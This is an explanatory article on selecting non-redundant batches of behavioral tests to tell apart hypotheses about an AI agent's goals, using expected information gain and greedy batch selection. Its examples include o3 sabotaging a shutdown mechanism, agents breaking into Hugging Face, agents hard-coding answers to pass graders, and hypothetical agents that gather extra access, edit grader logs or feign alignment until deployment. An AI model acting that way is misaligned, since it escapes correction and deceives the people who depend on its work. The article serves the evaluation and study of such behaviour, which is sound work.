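# Avoiding redundant tests when many agent evaluations run in parallel

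## Goal hypotheses, behavioral tests and the information in one test

Behavioral testing is a way of finding out what a trained AI agent is trying to achieve. An agent here is a language model that works through a task by itself, running code, reading files and using whatever accounts it has. An evaluator puts the agent in a scenario, records which of a few possible things it did, and compares that with what competing hypotheses about its goal predict. The evaluator can run hundreds of scenarios at once. But if the evaluator picks each test on its individual merits, many of them tend to probe the same distinction between goals, and they learn much less from the batch than its size suggests.

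Such tests are needed because different goals can produce the same behavior. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), describes several kinds of agent that training could produce. One kind cares about reward, or something close to it. Another plays along during training because deployment would give it power to pursue a long-term aim. A third has a patchwork of habits that happened to score well, such as hard-coding the answers to test cases. All of them would exploit a faulty reward signal in training. Once deployed, the agent seeking power might try to disable oversight, whereas the patchwork agent probably would not carry out such an unfamiliar plan. The essay offers no experiments, but its reasoning about training is enough to explain why a record of past behavior can leave an agent's goal uncertain.

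Investigators of real incidents face the same gap. In July 2026, during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then called for independent investigations into the "motives" behind such misbehavior, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved and reproduce the behavior in similar situations, which amounts to asking for behavioral tests.

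A smaller case shows how much a changed scenario can settle. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. A survival drive would explain that, but so would a misreading in which the model took the maths for its real job and the shutdown for an obstacle. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports rerunning the scenario with a prompt that put compliance with the shutdown first. The resistance disappeared in Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, and the team concluded that unclear instructions were the simpler explanation.

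A commenter disagreed, arguing that the model had worked out that a shutdown would interfere with its task but gave explicit instructions more weight. If he is right, the model would also comply once the instructions are explicit, so the new scenario cannot distinguish his explanation from the team's. The team itself says that the environment has too many confounding factors to give good evidence on self-preservation either way.

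A *goal hypothesis* is one candidate account of what the agent is trying to achieve. As the dispute shows, it must be specific enough to predict the agent's behavior in a test. "The agent has some tendency toward self-preservation" is too vague because it fits both sabotage and compliance, but "The agent will block a shutdown even against an explicit instruction" is specific enough. A *behavioral test* is a scenario in which the evaluator runs the agent and records its behavior as one of a few outcomes, and a *rollout* is one complete run of the agent on one test. The *pool* is the set of candidate tests the evaluator chooses from.

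Researchers can run many rollouts. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a later study of the shutdown scenario, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. But money, time and the attention needed to read the results are limited, so it still matters which tests go into the batch.

### A running example

Suppose an evaluator has a coding agent with a clean record, meaning that its programs passed the automatic grader and it stayed within the access it had. This record leaves two questions open. The *target question* is whether the agent pursues what the user asked for or what the grader records. The *stopping question* is whether it stops when the task is done or keeps acquiring access, such as more accounts and permissions. The answers combine into four goal hypotheses: user–stop, user–acquire, grader–stop and grader–acquire. The evaluator has no reason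 to favor any of them and so gives each a probability of one quarter.

The pool holds five tests. Test A is a coding task that the agent can pass without doing the work because the grader is faulty. Tests A′ and A″ are the same test with different programs to write. In test B, the agent has finished its task but still has its permissions, and the evaluator watches whether it leaves them alone or uses them to get more. Test B′ is a variant of B on a different system.

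The table gives the probability of the recorded outcome under each hypothesis.

| Test | Recorded outcome | user–stop | user–acquire | grader–stop | grader–acquire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | does the work | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A′ | does the work | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A″ | does the work | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | stops | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B′ | stops | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

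Each row is a *response profile*, the list of outcome probabilities that the goal hypotheses predict for one test. Tests with almost the same profile are *near-duplicates*, even if they look very different. For example, A might involve a sorting routine and A′ a tax calculator, but they are effectively the same test for an evaluator interested in these four hypotheses.

None of the probabilities is 0 or 1, because agents do not always act on their goals. A user-directed agent may get stuck on a hard program and take the shortcut, and a grader-directed one may never notice that the grader is faulty.

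Real agents have behaved like the one in test A. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describes a run in which DeepSeek V3 had to reproduce a paper's results, failed to render a file, and answered with a hard-coded value. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. Neither observation identifies a goal, because an agent that wants a high recorded score would behave this way, and so might one that wanted to help but gave up.

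### Where the predictions come from

The evaluator has to fill in the table before running any tests, and the easiest way is by reasoning. For example, if the agent cares only about the grader's record, and the grader will accept an empty program, the agent has little reason to write a full one. The evaluator can infer the direction of the effect this way with some confidence, but can learn almost nothing about whether the right figure is 0.95 or 0.80.

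An evaluator can estimate how likely each outcome is under a goal hypothesis by instructing a language model to act on that goal, running it through the scenario many times and counting the outcomes. These simulations generate pairs of hypothesis and outcome. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023), a review of methods for choosing experiments, notes that a way of generating such pairs is enough to define the value of an experiment. However, a model playing a part may behave differently from a model that has the goal.

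Agents trained to have known characteristics are more realistic. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models by training an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties. For each model, they generated 50 scenarios designed to bring out the behavior, had a classifier grade the responses from 0 to 10, and measured the share that scored at least 5. All 56 models showed their behavior more strongly than Llama did without this training.

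Each cell of the table needs a share like this, and 50 runs estimate it fairly well, since a measured 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.03. But *AuditBench* supplies only part of a table, because it measures each model on scenarios made for that model's behavior, while the evaluator needs results for every hypothesis on every test. Flattery is also more a habit than a goal. The training method also made a good deal of difference to how easily an automated investigator could find a model's behavior, and models trained on documents describing the behavior were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. A profile measured on purpose-built agents may therefore be inaccurate for an agent that picked up the same goal in ordinary training.

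A profile is specific to the exact wording of the test, whatever method is used. In the shutdown experiments, behavior changed with the strength and clarity of the instruction to allow shutdown, and models were less likely to follow that instruction when it was in the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message) than when it was in the user's message. So two scenarios that look like variants can have different profiles, and an evaluator who assumes that B′ behaves like B should check this with a few runs.

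Staged scenarios also differ from real work. The DeepMind team found that Gemini often interpreted the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle it was meant to solve. When Anthropic reviewed cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, it tried to replicate the behavior in simulated environments and discussed how hard it is to build evaluations that predict real-world behavior. Its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment that severe.

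### Entropy and updating

With the table in hand, the evaluator can put a number on what a test is worth. That takes a measure of uncertainty, and the usual one is *entropy*. For a list of probabilities p it is

H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p,

in units of bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Four equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 2 bits, one for the target question and one for the stopping question. Entropy falls as belief concentrates on fewer hypotheses, and it reaches zero when the evaluator is certain.

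After each outcome, the evaluator updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observed outcome, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the agent does the work in test A, the products are 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.2375 for each user-directed hypothesis and 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 for each grader-directed one. They add up to 0.5, so the new probabilities are 0.475, 0.475, 0.025 and 0.025. The evaluator is now 95% confident that the agent is user-directed, but its beliefs about the stopping question haven't changed. The entropy has dropped from 2 bits to 1.286, so the test provided 0.714 bits of information. If the agent had taken the shortcut, the probabilities for the user-directed and grader-directed hypotheses would be swapped.

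Both outcomes of test A give the same information gain, but that is a special case. In another test, the leftover permissions might include write access to the grader's log. A grader–acquire agent would edit the log with probability 0.95, and an agent fitting any of the other three hypotheses would do so with probability 0.05. The evaluator gains 1.209 bits if the agent edits the log and 0.317 bits if it does not. The evaluator cannot know before the run which gain it will get, so it weights each by its probability (0.275 and 0.725), for an average of 0.562 bits.

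### The score

This average is the test's *score*: the expected information, in bits, that one test taken alone gives about which hypothesis is true. Written with y for the outcome and H standing alone for the unknown hypothesis, it is

I(y;H) = H(y) − E[H(y|H)],

where H(…) with a bracket means entropy and E means an average over the hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities.

H(y) is the evaluator's uncertainty about the outcome before the run, with the predictions of all the hypotheses combined. E[H(y|H)] is the average uncertainty that would remain if the evaluator knew which hypothesis was true. A test scores high when the outcome is hard to predict beforehand but would be easy to predict under any one hypothesis. This can only happen if the hypotheses predict different outcomes.

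Both terms matter. If a task is worded so vaguely that the agent behaves one way or the other with probability one half whatever its goal, H(y) is one bit, the most a yes/no outcome can have, but the second term is also one bit, so the score is zero. An evaluator who looked only for unpredictable outcomes would rate this test above A. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) criticize an older method for dropping the second term, which leaves it unable to distinguish ignorance about the hypothesis from noise in the observation.

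For test A, the two user-directed hypotheses and the two grader-directed ones balance, so "does the work" has an overall probability of 0.5 and H(y) = 1 bit. Under any single hypothesis the outcome splits 0.95 to 0.05, with an entropy of 0.286 bits. The score is 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits, the same as the drop in entropy worked out above. For test B the overall probability is also 0.5, but a 0.9 to 0.1 split has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so B scores 0.531 bits. These scores are sensitive to the probabilities in the table. If A's were 0.90 and 0.10, A would score the same as B.

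*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) derives this measure of a test's information from a rule that scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. Suppose the true hypothesis is user–stop. Nineteen times in twenty, test A raises its probability from 0.25 to 0.475, and the evaluator's score rises by 0.926 bits. One time in twenty, the agent takes the shortcut anyway, the probability falls to 0.025, and the score drops by 3.322 bits. The average gain is 0.714 bits, which already accounts for the times when the test misleads.

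*Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* traces this idea to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who in 1956 described how to compare experiments by the information they are expected to yield. The quantity is called *expected information gain* in experimental design and BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement) in machine learning. Houlsby and colleagues gave it the second name when they used it to choose which data points a classifier should learn from next. They preferred the form with H(y) because it needs only the predicted outcome probabilities, while computing the drop in uncertainty about the hypothesis directly takes a separate Bayesian update for every possible outcome of every candidate test. With four hypotheses, both forms are easy to compute.

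The closest published application to testing agents' goals is in robotics. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) describes a way to learn how a person would like a robot to act. The unknown is a reward function, a set of weights on features of the robot's motion. Each query shows the person two motions and asks which is better. The answers are noisy, and Bayes' rule uses them to update the belief about the weights. The most informative query is the one with the highest expected information gain. The same calculations apply unchanged to tests of agents, but the person in the robotics study is answering a question about their own preferences, whereas an agent under test isn't asked about its goals and may behave differently if it recognizes the test.

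The score depends on the evaluator's current beliefs and on the accuracy of the table. Test A would score zero for an evaluator who already knew the answer to the target question. Rainforth and colleagues note that the method's effectiveness depends on how well the model of outcomes matches reality, and they recommend simpler rules of thumb where no accurate model is available. For goals, the most worrying error is probably a missing column. If the true goal is not on the list, the evaluator can run high-scoring tests, see the entropy fall toward zero and become confident in the wrong hypothesis.

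In the running example, A′ and A″ have the same profile as A, so all three score 0.714 bits, and B′ has the same score as B, 0.531 bits. An evaluator who has room for three tests and picks the highest scores will therefore run the faulty-grader test three times and never run the leftover-permissions test.

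## Why the highest-scoring tests duplicate each other

*Top-k selection* picks the k tests with the highest individual scores. It is quick because the evaluator scores each test only once and then sorts the list. *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) shows, for image classifiers, that this is equivalent to choosing the batch with the largest total score. The lecture slides *Submodularity & Batch Acquisition* attribute the method's failure to maximizing this total, which is right only if the information from a batch equals the sum of the information from each test.

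After seeing the agent do the work in one test, an evaluator may already be 95% sure of the answer to the target question, so a second test of that question usually adds little information. A batch should therefore be judged by its *joint information*, the information that all its outcomes together are expected to give about the true hypothesis. The *overlap* is the amount that top-k selection counts more than once, and it equals the sum of the tests' individual scores minus the joint information. Kirsch and colleagues prove that overlap is never negative, assuming that the test outcomes are independent of each other once the hypothesis is fixed.

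### The running example with two and three tests

Suppose the evaluator can afford two tests. The three copies of A have the highest scores, so top-k selection picks A and A′.

| Batch | Sum of scores (bits) | Joint information (bits) | Overlap (bits) | Chance of naming the right hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0 | 0.475 |
| A and A′ | 1.427 | 0.880 | 0.547 | 0.475 |
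| A and B | 1.245 | 1.245 | 0 | 0.855 |

A′ adds only 0.167 bits to A. B adds its full score of 0.531 bits, because A's outcome has no bearing on the stopping question. A and B therefore make a better batch than A and A′, even though B scores lower than A′.

The last column gives the chance that the evaluator's best guess after the tests is correct, and running A′ does not improve it. If the two runs agree, the evaluator makes the same guess as after A alone, with more confidence. If they disagree, the evidence cancels out and all four hypotheses are equally likely again. In both cases the evaluator still knows nothing about the stopping question and has to guess its answer. With A and B, the guess is right whenever neither outcome is misleading, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.

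With room for three tests, top-k selection adds A″. The three scores add up to 2.141 bits, but the joint information is 0.957 bits, so more than half of the sum is overlap. The chance of naming the right hypothesis rises only to 0.496. More copies of A would not help much, because they all concern the target question, and the evaluator has only one bit of uncertainty about it. The joint information therefore cannot exceed 1 bit, and the chance of a correct guess cannot exceed one half.

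Kirsch and colleagues found the same failure in image classification. Top-k selection did worse than random selection on a set of handwritten digits that contained three slightly different copies of each image.

### Why the copies rank together

A test's score depends only on its response profile and the evaluator's current beliefs. Tests with nearly the same profile therefore get nearly the same score and end up next to each other when the evaluator sorts the list. If a pool held thirty variants of A and five of B, the variants of A would take the first thirty places, and a batch of the top twenty would contain no test of the stopping question.

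Variants of A stay together in the ranking even when their profiles contain errors. If the evaluator estimated each entry from 50 runs, one variant could easily come out at 0.98 and 0.02, for a score of 0.859, and another at 0.92 and 0.08, for a score of 0.598. The second variant would still rank above B, and the top places would go to the variants with the luckiest measurements.

Copies of high-scoring tests also lose value fastest. A copy of A keeps 23% of its score once A is in the batch, compared with 40% for a copy of B once B is in. The lecture slides report a similar pattern for a classifier learning handwritten digits. As the classifier received more labels, the ranking of images by score changed fastest among those that had scored highest.

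### Where near-duplicates come from

All this does harm mainly when several tests probe the same distinction, which is probably common in pools of agent tests because varying an existing scenario is easier than writing a realistic new one.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that turns a written description of one behavior, such as self-preservation, into a suite of scenarios, then runs and grades them. With its diversity setting at 0.2, a suite of 50 tests consists of ten distinct scenarios and four altered versions of each. This suits the tool's purpose of measuring how often a model shows the behavior. But an evaluator choosing tests from this suite to tell goals apart would have at most ten distinct scenarios, all aimed at one behavior.

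To measure how much the altered versions differ in effect, the team also had a judge model grade every run from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appeared. The grades hardly varied between a scenario's versions when their average was very high or very low, and varied a lot only when it was middling. Repeated runs of an unaltered scenario followed the same pattern. Changing a scenario's details therefore seems to matter little if the scenario reliably brings out a behavior or reliably fails to. High-scoring tests like A need such scenarios, since their profiles have entries close to 0 and 1. The experiment did not compare models with different goals, though, so it covers only part of a response profile.

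Many scenarios also come from one language model following one set of instructions. In the agent-safety benchmark *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an automated process produced 960 of the 1,072 scenarios, an average of 60 for each of 16 types of risk. Two people reviewed 160 of them for correct labeling, realism and tool design, and 95.9% of their judgments were passes. But these criteria, like the scores in top-k selection, apply to each scenario by itself, so two scenarios that test the same thing could both pass.

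The choice of generator can also bias a pool of tests. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write political test questions, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a Democratic slant.

Popular themes also lead to repeated tests. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, grouped the prompts of five safety benchmarks by meaning and found that one benchmark concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm. A collection of published agent tests would probably include many versions of the shutdown scenario.

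Some published test sets contain many near-copies. AdvBench is a set of 520 harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that over 45% of them are near-identical, a far higher share than in a set of school maths problems cut to the same size.

Filtering can reduce the measured rate of near-duplicates to zero. *NexForge* (2026) describes a set of 5,600 generated agent scenarios, built with a filter that rejected new scenarios resembling earlier ones. No pair in the set had a similarity above 0.85, on a scale where 1 means the same text. The filter and the audit used the same model to compare texts, so the audit confirms that the filter worked but does not independently measure diversity.

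### What text similarity misses

None of those sets is meant to distinguish an agent's goals, and a low rate of similar texts would not prove that a set could do so. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) is a good example because its developers tried to make the tests diverse and published figures on their diversity. It tests whether AI assistants support their users' control over their own lives, through six behaviors such as asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user. For each behavior, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate tests, prompted each time with a few handwritten examples and one of 78 sentences of context. GPT-4.1 then graded the candidates, and the team kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 clusters by meaning and took the most central test from each.

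They measured the diversity of the resulting 500 tests in two ways. The first was the average similarity in wording between pairs of tests, with extra weight on rare words, where 0 means no words in common and 1 means the same words in the same proportions. This average was between 0.020 and 0.048, depending on the behavior. The second was the entropy of the tests' spread over 20 topics, calculated with natural logarithms. It was between 2.88 and 2.94, close to the 3.00 of a perfectly even spread. There were no exact duplicates.

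These figures are weaker evidence than they look, even about the text. Five hundred tests form 124,750 pairs. If every test had one close twin, only 250 of them would have a similarity near 1, and the average would rise by about 0.002. Twenty scenarios on different topics, each reworded 25 times, would still get the perfect topic-spread score of 3.00. The clustering step makes such twins unlikely in *HumanAgencyBench*, but a reader could not detect them from the summary figures alone.

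For an evaluator interested in goals, the bigger problem is that the 500 tests for a behavior all probe that one behavior. One user might ask the assistant to decide whether they should quit their job, and another whether they should move abroad. The requests share few words, but an assistant that aims to please would probably make both decisions, and one that aims to protect users' independence would probably leave both to them. The tests are therefore near-duplicates for telling those two goals apart. Sturgeon and colleagues need varied settings because they average the 500 results into one score, but that variety does not help an evaluator distinguish more goals.

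Texts that look alike can also behave differently. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that stopped refusing a harmful request when the request was reworded. Sturgeon and colleagues found that one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became less likely to ask clarifying questions after almost any addition to the query, even a word limit, though other models were less sensitive. Removing tests with similar texts could therefore remove one with a different profile while leaving many that share the same profile.

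*Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) measures redundancy between two questions by how similar their wording is and by how similarly they rank a set of models. Each measure finds overlaps that the other misses. The ranking measure is closer to what an evaluator of goals needs, because it compares behavior across models much as a response profile compares behavior across hypotheses.

### When parallel runs repeat each other

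Similar starting points can make parallel runs redundant too. Murali, Coelho and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Parallel Sampling*, using agents that answer questions by searching documents or the web. A common way to improve such an agent is to run it several times in parallel on the same question. They ran four copies and counted a question as solved if at least one answered correctly.

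The runs tended to start with almost the same search. In standard parallel runs, two queries typically had about 80% of their words in common. Similar queries returned similar documents, and every later step built on those documents. In a preliminary study, most of the questions that all four runs failed had similar first queries and heavily overlapping documents. One question asked which NASA award had funded a particular researcher's work. All four runs put every name in the question into a single query, found the same wrong award number in a different paper, and never corrected the mistake.

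The remedy was to have the model write 16 candidate queries at once, pick the four furthest apart, and start one run from each. This raised the typical distance to about 0.85. On questions that require combining several facts, the share solved rose by five to seven points on average for the same amount of computing. Three of the four runs now found the right NASA award. Adding randomness to the model's output helped the standard method somewhat, but it still performed worse. However, the smaller of the two Gemma models did slightly worse with the new method on one set of questions.

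The study covers only search agents, and Murali and colleagues leave open whether agents that write code behave the same way. It also counts one right answer out of four as success, while an evaluator learns from every outcome. The study is still relevant to the assumption behind the joint information of A and A′. If a coding agent approached both tasks in the same way, the two outcomes would agree more often than the response profiles imply. In the extreme case, A′ would always have the same outcome as A, and the pair would give 0.714 bits, the same as A alone, instead of 0.880.

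### Checking a batch by hand

The quickest check is to write down the response profile of each proposed test, marking each entry as high or low. Tests with the same pattern may be near-duplicates. A, A′ and A″ are all high, high, low, low, while B is high, low, high, low. Tests with exactly opposite patterns may also be near-duplicates, because recording "takes the shortcut" instead of "does the work" in test A would swap the highs and lows without changing the test.

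When two tests' patterns match only in part, the evaluator can calculate the overlap. One example is test A paired with the test in which the agent has write access to the grader's log. The log test scores 0.562 bits, and only grader–acquire predicts an edit, so its pattern neither matches A's nor reverses it. The evaluator first finds the probability of each combination of outcomes by multiplying the two outcomes' probabilities under each hypothesis, then averaging the products over the four equally likely hypotheses.

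| Outcomes of A and the log test | user–stop | user–acquire | grader–stop | grader–acquire | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| does the work, edits the log | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.03625 |
| does the work, leaves the log | 0.9025 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.46375 |
| takes the shortcut, edits the log | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.9025 | 0.23875 |
| takes the shortcut, leaves the log | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.26125 |

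The overlap is the sum of the entropies of the separate outcomes minus the entropy of the combinations:

overlap = H(y₁) + H(y₂) − H(y₁, y₂).

The noise terms E[H(y|H)] cancel when the joint information is subtracted from the sum of the scores, because they are the same in both. The outcome of A has an entropy of 1 bit, the outcome of the log test has 0.849 bits, and the joint outcome, in the last column of the table, has 1.687 bits. The overlap is therefore 1 + 0.849 − 1.687 = 0.162 bits, and the joint information is 0.714 + 0.562 − 0.162 = 1.114 bits. The log test is a much better test to pair with A than A′ is, but a worse one than B, even though it scores higher than B.

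For a larger batch, the evaluator adds one entropy per test and lists every combination of results. Ten yes/no tests already have 1,024 combinations, so it is easier to check pairs of tests, which a spreadsheet can do for hundreds of tests. But checking pairs can miss redundancy among three or more tests. Suppose a third test showed whether the agent was either user–stop or grader–acquire, rather than one of the other two. If this test and the tests of the target and stopping questions were all free of noise, no two of them would overlap. Yet any two would settle both questions, so the third would add nothing.

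Low overlap alone does not make a batch good, since two tests that score zero have no overlap. Large batches of high-scoring tests always have some. The total uncertainty across the four hypotheses is only 2 bits, so ten tests scoring 0.7 bits each must overlap by at least 5 bits, however well the evaluator chose them. It is therefore more useful to compare batches of the same size, where the better batch is the one with more joint information.

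## Choosing a batch by its joint information

An evaluator can use joint information to find a good batch as well as to compare two finished ones. In the running example, five tests allow only ten batches of three, so the evaluator can calculate the joint information of each and choose the batch with the highest value. A pool of 500 tests allows about 2.5 × 10²⁰ batches of ten, which is too many to check, so evaluators usually build the batch one test at a time.

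### Marginal gains

For a batch of k tests with outcomes y₁ to yₖ, the joint information is

I(y₁,…,yₖ;H) = H(y₁,…,yₖ) − E[H(y₁,…,yₖ|H)].

This is the formula for the score with a list of outcomes in place of a single one. Kirsch and colleagues call their method of selecting batches by this quantity BatchBALD. *Sampling-Based Batch Sequential Design by Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2026) lists the quantity as "Joint-EIG", the batch version of Lindley's expected information gain.

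The formula also shows why overlap is never negative when the outcomes are independent given the hypothesis. The first term, the uncertainty about all the outcomes together, is at most the sum of the uncertainties about each one, H(y₁) + … + H(yₖ). Independence makes the second term equal to the sum of the tests' separate noise terms. The difference, which is the joint information, is therefore at most the sum of the tests' scores.

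A rule from information theory, the chain rule, splits the joint information into one contribution per test:

I(y₁,…,yₖ;H) = I(y₁;H) + I(y₂;H|y₁) + … + I(yₖ;H|y₁,…,yₖ₋₁).

The first term is the score of the first test. Each later term is a *marginal gain*, the amount a test adds to the joint information of the tests before it. To calculate I(y₂;H|y₁), the evaluator updates the beliefs and recalculates the second test's score for each possible outcome of the first test, then averages the results.

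If the agent does the work in A, the evaluator becomes 95% confident that it is user-directed, so the chance that it also does the work in A′ is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. The entropy of a 0.905 to 0.095 split is 0.453 bits. Subtracting the noise term of 0.286 leaves 0.167 bits. The result is the same if the agent takes the shortcut in A, so the marginal gain of A′ after A is 0.167 bits. The evaluator can calculate this before running any tests.

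The order of the tests changes how much information each one adds but not the total. Test A followed by the test with write access to the grader's log gives 0.714 + 0.400 = 1.114 bits, and the reverse order gives 0.562 + 0.552 = 1.114 bits.

### Conditional greedy selection

*Conditional greedy selection* starts with the highest-scoring test, then repeatedly adds the test with the largest marginal gain. It needs only the response profiles and the current probabilities of the hypotheses. The evaluator keeps a table with one column per hypothesis and one row for each combination of outcomes that the batch so far could produce. Each entry is the probability of the row's outcomes under the column's hypothesis.

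1. Start with an empty batch, whose working table is a single row of 1s.
2. For each test outside the batch, split every row into one row per outcome of that test, and multiply each entry by the probability that the hypothesis gives to the outcome.
3. Average each new row over the hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities. The averages are the probabilities of the combinations. Calculate their entropy.
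4. Subtract the noise terms E[H(y|H)] of the new test and of every test in the batch. The result is the joint information that the batch would have with the new test in it.
5. Add the test with the highest result, keep its working table, and return to step 2 until the batch is full.

In the running example, the marginal gains in bits are:

| Step | A | A′ | A″ | B | B′ | Test added | Joint information |
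|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.531 | 0.531 | A | 0.714 |
| 2 | – | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.531 | 0.531 | B | 1.245 |
| 3 | – | 0.167 | 0.167 | – | 0.211 | B′ | 1.456 |

In the third step, after A and B, the working table has four rows. The row for "does the work, stops" contains 0.855, 0.095, 0.045 and 0.005. The evaluator splits this row by the outcome of B′ and averages, which gives a probability of 0.205 that the agent stops again and 0.045 that it acquires access this time. The other three rows give the same two numbers. The eight combinations have an entropy of 2.680 bits. Subtracting the three noise terms, which total 1.224 bits, leaves 1.456 bits of joint information.

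B′ is the third test chosen, even though it is noisier than A′ and started with a lower score. One run of A leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty about the target question, while one run of B leaves 0.469 bits about the stopping question. A′ would remove 58% of the remaining uncertainty on its question and B′ only 45%, but B′ would remove more bits because more uncertainty remains on its question. A fourth test would be A′, bringing the total information to 1.622 bits. All five tests together provide 1.700 bits.

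The joint information of the ten possible batches of three ranges from 0.957 bits, for the three copies of A that top-k selection picks, to 1.456 bits for the greedy batch, with an average of 1.379 bits. Choosing three tests at random would therefore usually give much more information than taking the three with the highest scores.

B′, the last test in the greedy batch, gives the evaluator a better idea of how far to trust its best guess. It does not make that guess more accurate, just as adding A′ to A did not. The chance of naming the right hypothesis stays at 0.855.

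### How close greedy selection comes to the best batch

The marginal gain of a test never increases as the batch grows. This property is called *submodularity*, or diminishing returns. That is, if batch S′ contains every test in batch S but not test t, then t adds at least as much to S as to S′.

The proof is short. The gain from adding t to S is

H(yₜ|y_S) − E[H(yₜ|H)],

where y_S stands for the outcomes of the tests in S. The second term belongs to t alone, because the other outcomes have no bearing on yₜ once the hypothesis is known. The first term is the average uncertainty about yₜ that remains after the evaluator sees the outcomes of S. Seeing more outcomes cannot raise that average, so the gain can only shrink or stay the same. Kirsch and colleagues prove the same thing by comparing the effect of adding two points separately with the effect of adding them together.

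They then apply a 1978 theorem by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher. For a submodular quantity that never decreases as the set grows, greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best set of the same size.

Suppose the best batch of k tests has joint information V and the greedy batch has reached G so far. Adding all k tests of the best batch to the greedy one would bring it to at least V, so together they would add at least V − G. By diminishing returns, their separate gains sum to at least that much, so at least one of them has a gain of (V − G)/k or more. Greedy selection adds a test with at least that gain, so each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × V, which is always less than V/e, so the greedy batch has more than 63% of the best batch's joint information. The guarantee is somewhat higher for small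 batches, at 75% for two tests, 70% for three and 65% for ten.

The same reasoning gives a sharper bound for a finished batch. No batch of k tests can have more joint information than the finished batch's joint information plus the k largest gains still available. After A, B and B′, only A′ and A″ are left, with gains of 0.167 each. So no batch of three can exceed 1.789 bits, and the greedy batch has at least 81% of the maximum. The greedy batch is the best one here, but the evaluator could not check that directly in a large pool.

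Greedy selection can miss the best batch when one test partly distinguishes all the hypotheses. Suppose the pool also contains test M, an open-ended task after which a reviewer sorts the agent's transcript into one of four categories, one for each hypothesis. Under each hypothesis, the transcript has a 0.75 probability of being sorted into the matching category and a 0.083 probability for each of the others. M alone provides 0.792 bits, more than any other test, so greedy selection picks it first. Adding A contributes another 0.436 bits, for a total of 1.228, but A and B together provide 1.245.

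The loss here is about 1%, and an evaluator can often recover such losses by trying swaps. *BayesAME* (2026), which selects items for evaluating AI models, rules out checking every possible batch of more than two items because that takes too much computation. It instead uses a local search that exchanges one item at a time. In the example, exchanging M for B gives the best pair.

*BatchGFN* (Malik, Lahlou and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural network to propose whole batches, as an alternative to greedy selection. The network is more likely to propose batches with more joint information. On a toy curve-fitting problem, with batches of ten from a pool of 2,000, its batches were about as good as the greedy ones, and it ran about 10% faster. The joint information has an exact formula in that problem, so estimation error did not affect the comparison.

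The 63% is relative to the best single batch that the evaluator could assemble from this pool, with joint information calculated from this table of response profiles. If the pool has no test of the stopping question, the guarantee still holds, but even the best batch is poor. The guarantee also doesn't cover how the batch compares with *adaptive selection*, in which the evaluator sees some outcomes before choosing the next tests.

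Diminishing returns hold only on average over the possible outcomes. After A and A′, A″ adds 0.077 bits on average, but only 0.010 bits if A and A′ agreed. If they disagreed, the target question is as uncertain as it was at the start, and A″ adds its full 0.714 bits. An adaptive evaluator can see which case applies before deciding whether to run A″, but a batch has to be chosen by its average gain.

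*Near-Optimality and Robustness of Greedy Algorithms for Bayesian Pool-Based Active Learning* (Nguyen, 2015) studies the entropy of the outcomes, a close relative of joint information. Greedy selection by this entropy is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best value when the whole set is chosen in advance, but no fixed percentage is guaranteed when each outcome arrives before the next choice. Kirsch and colleagues extend their guarantee to a sequence of batches, but only under idealized conditions. Their argument relies on each new label reducing the information left in the remaining candidates, and the disagreement between A and A′ is a counterexample.

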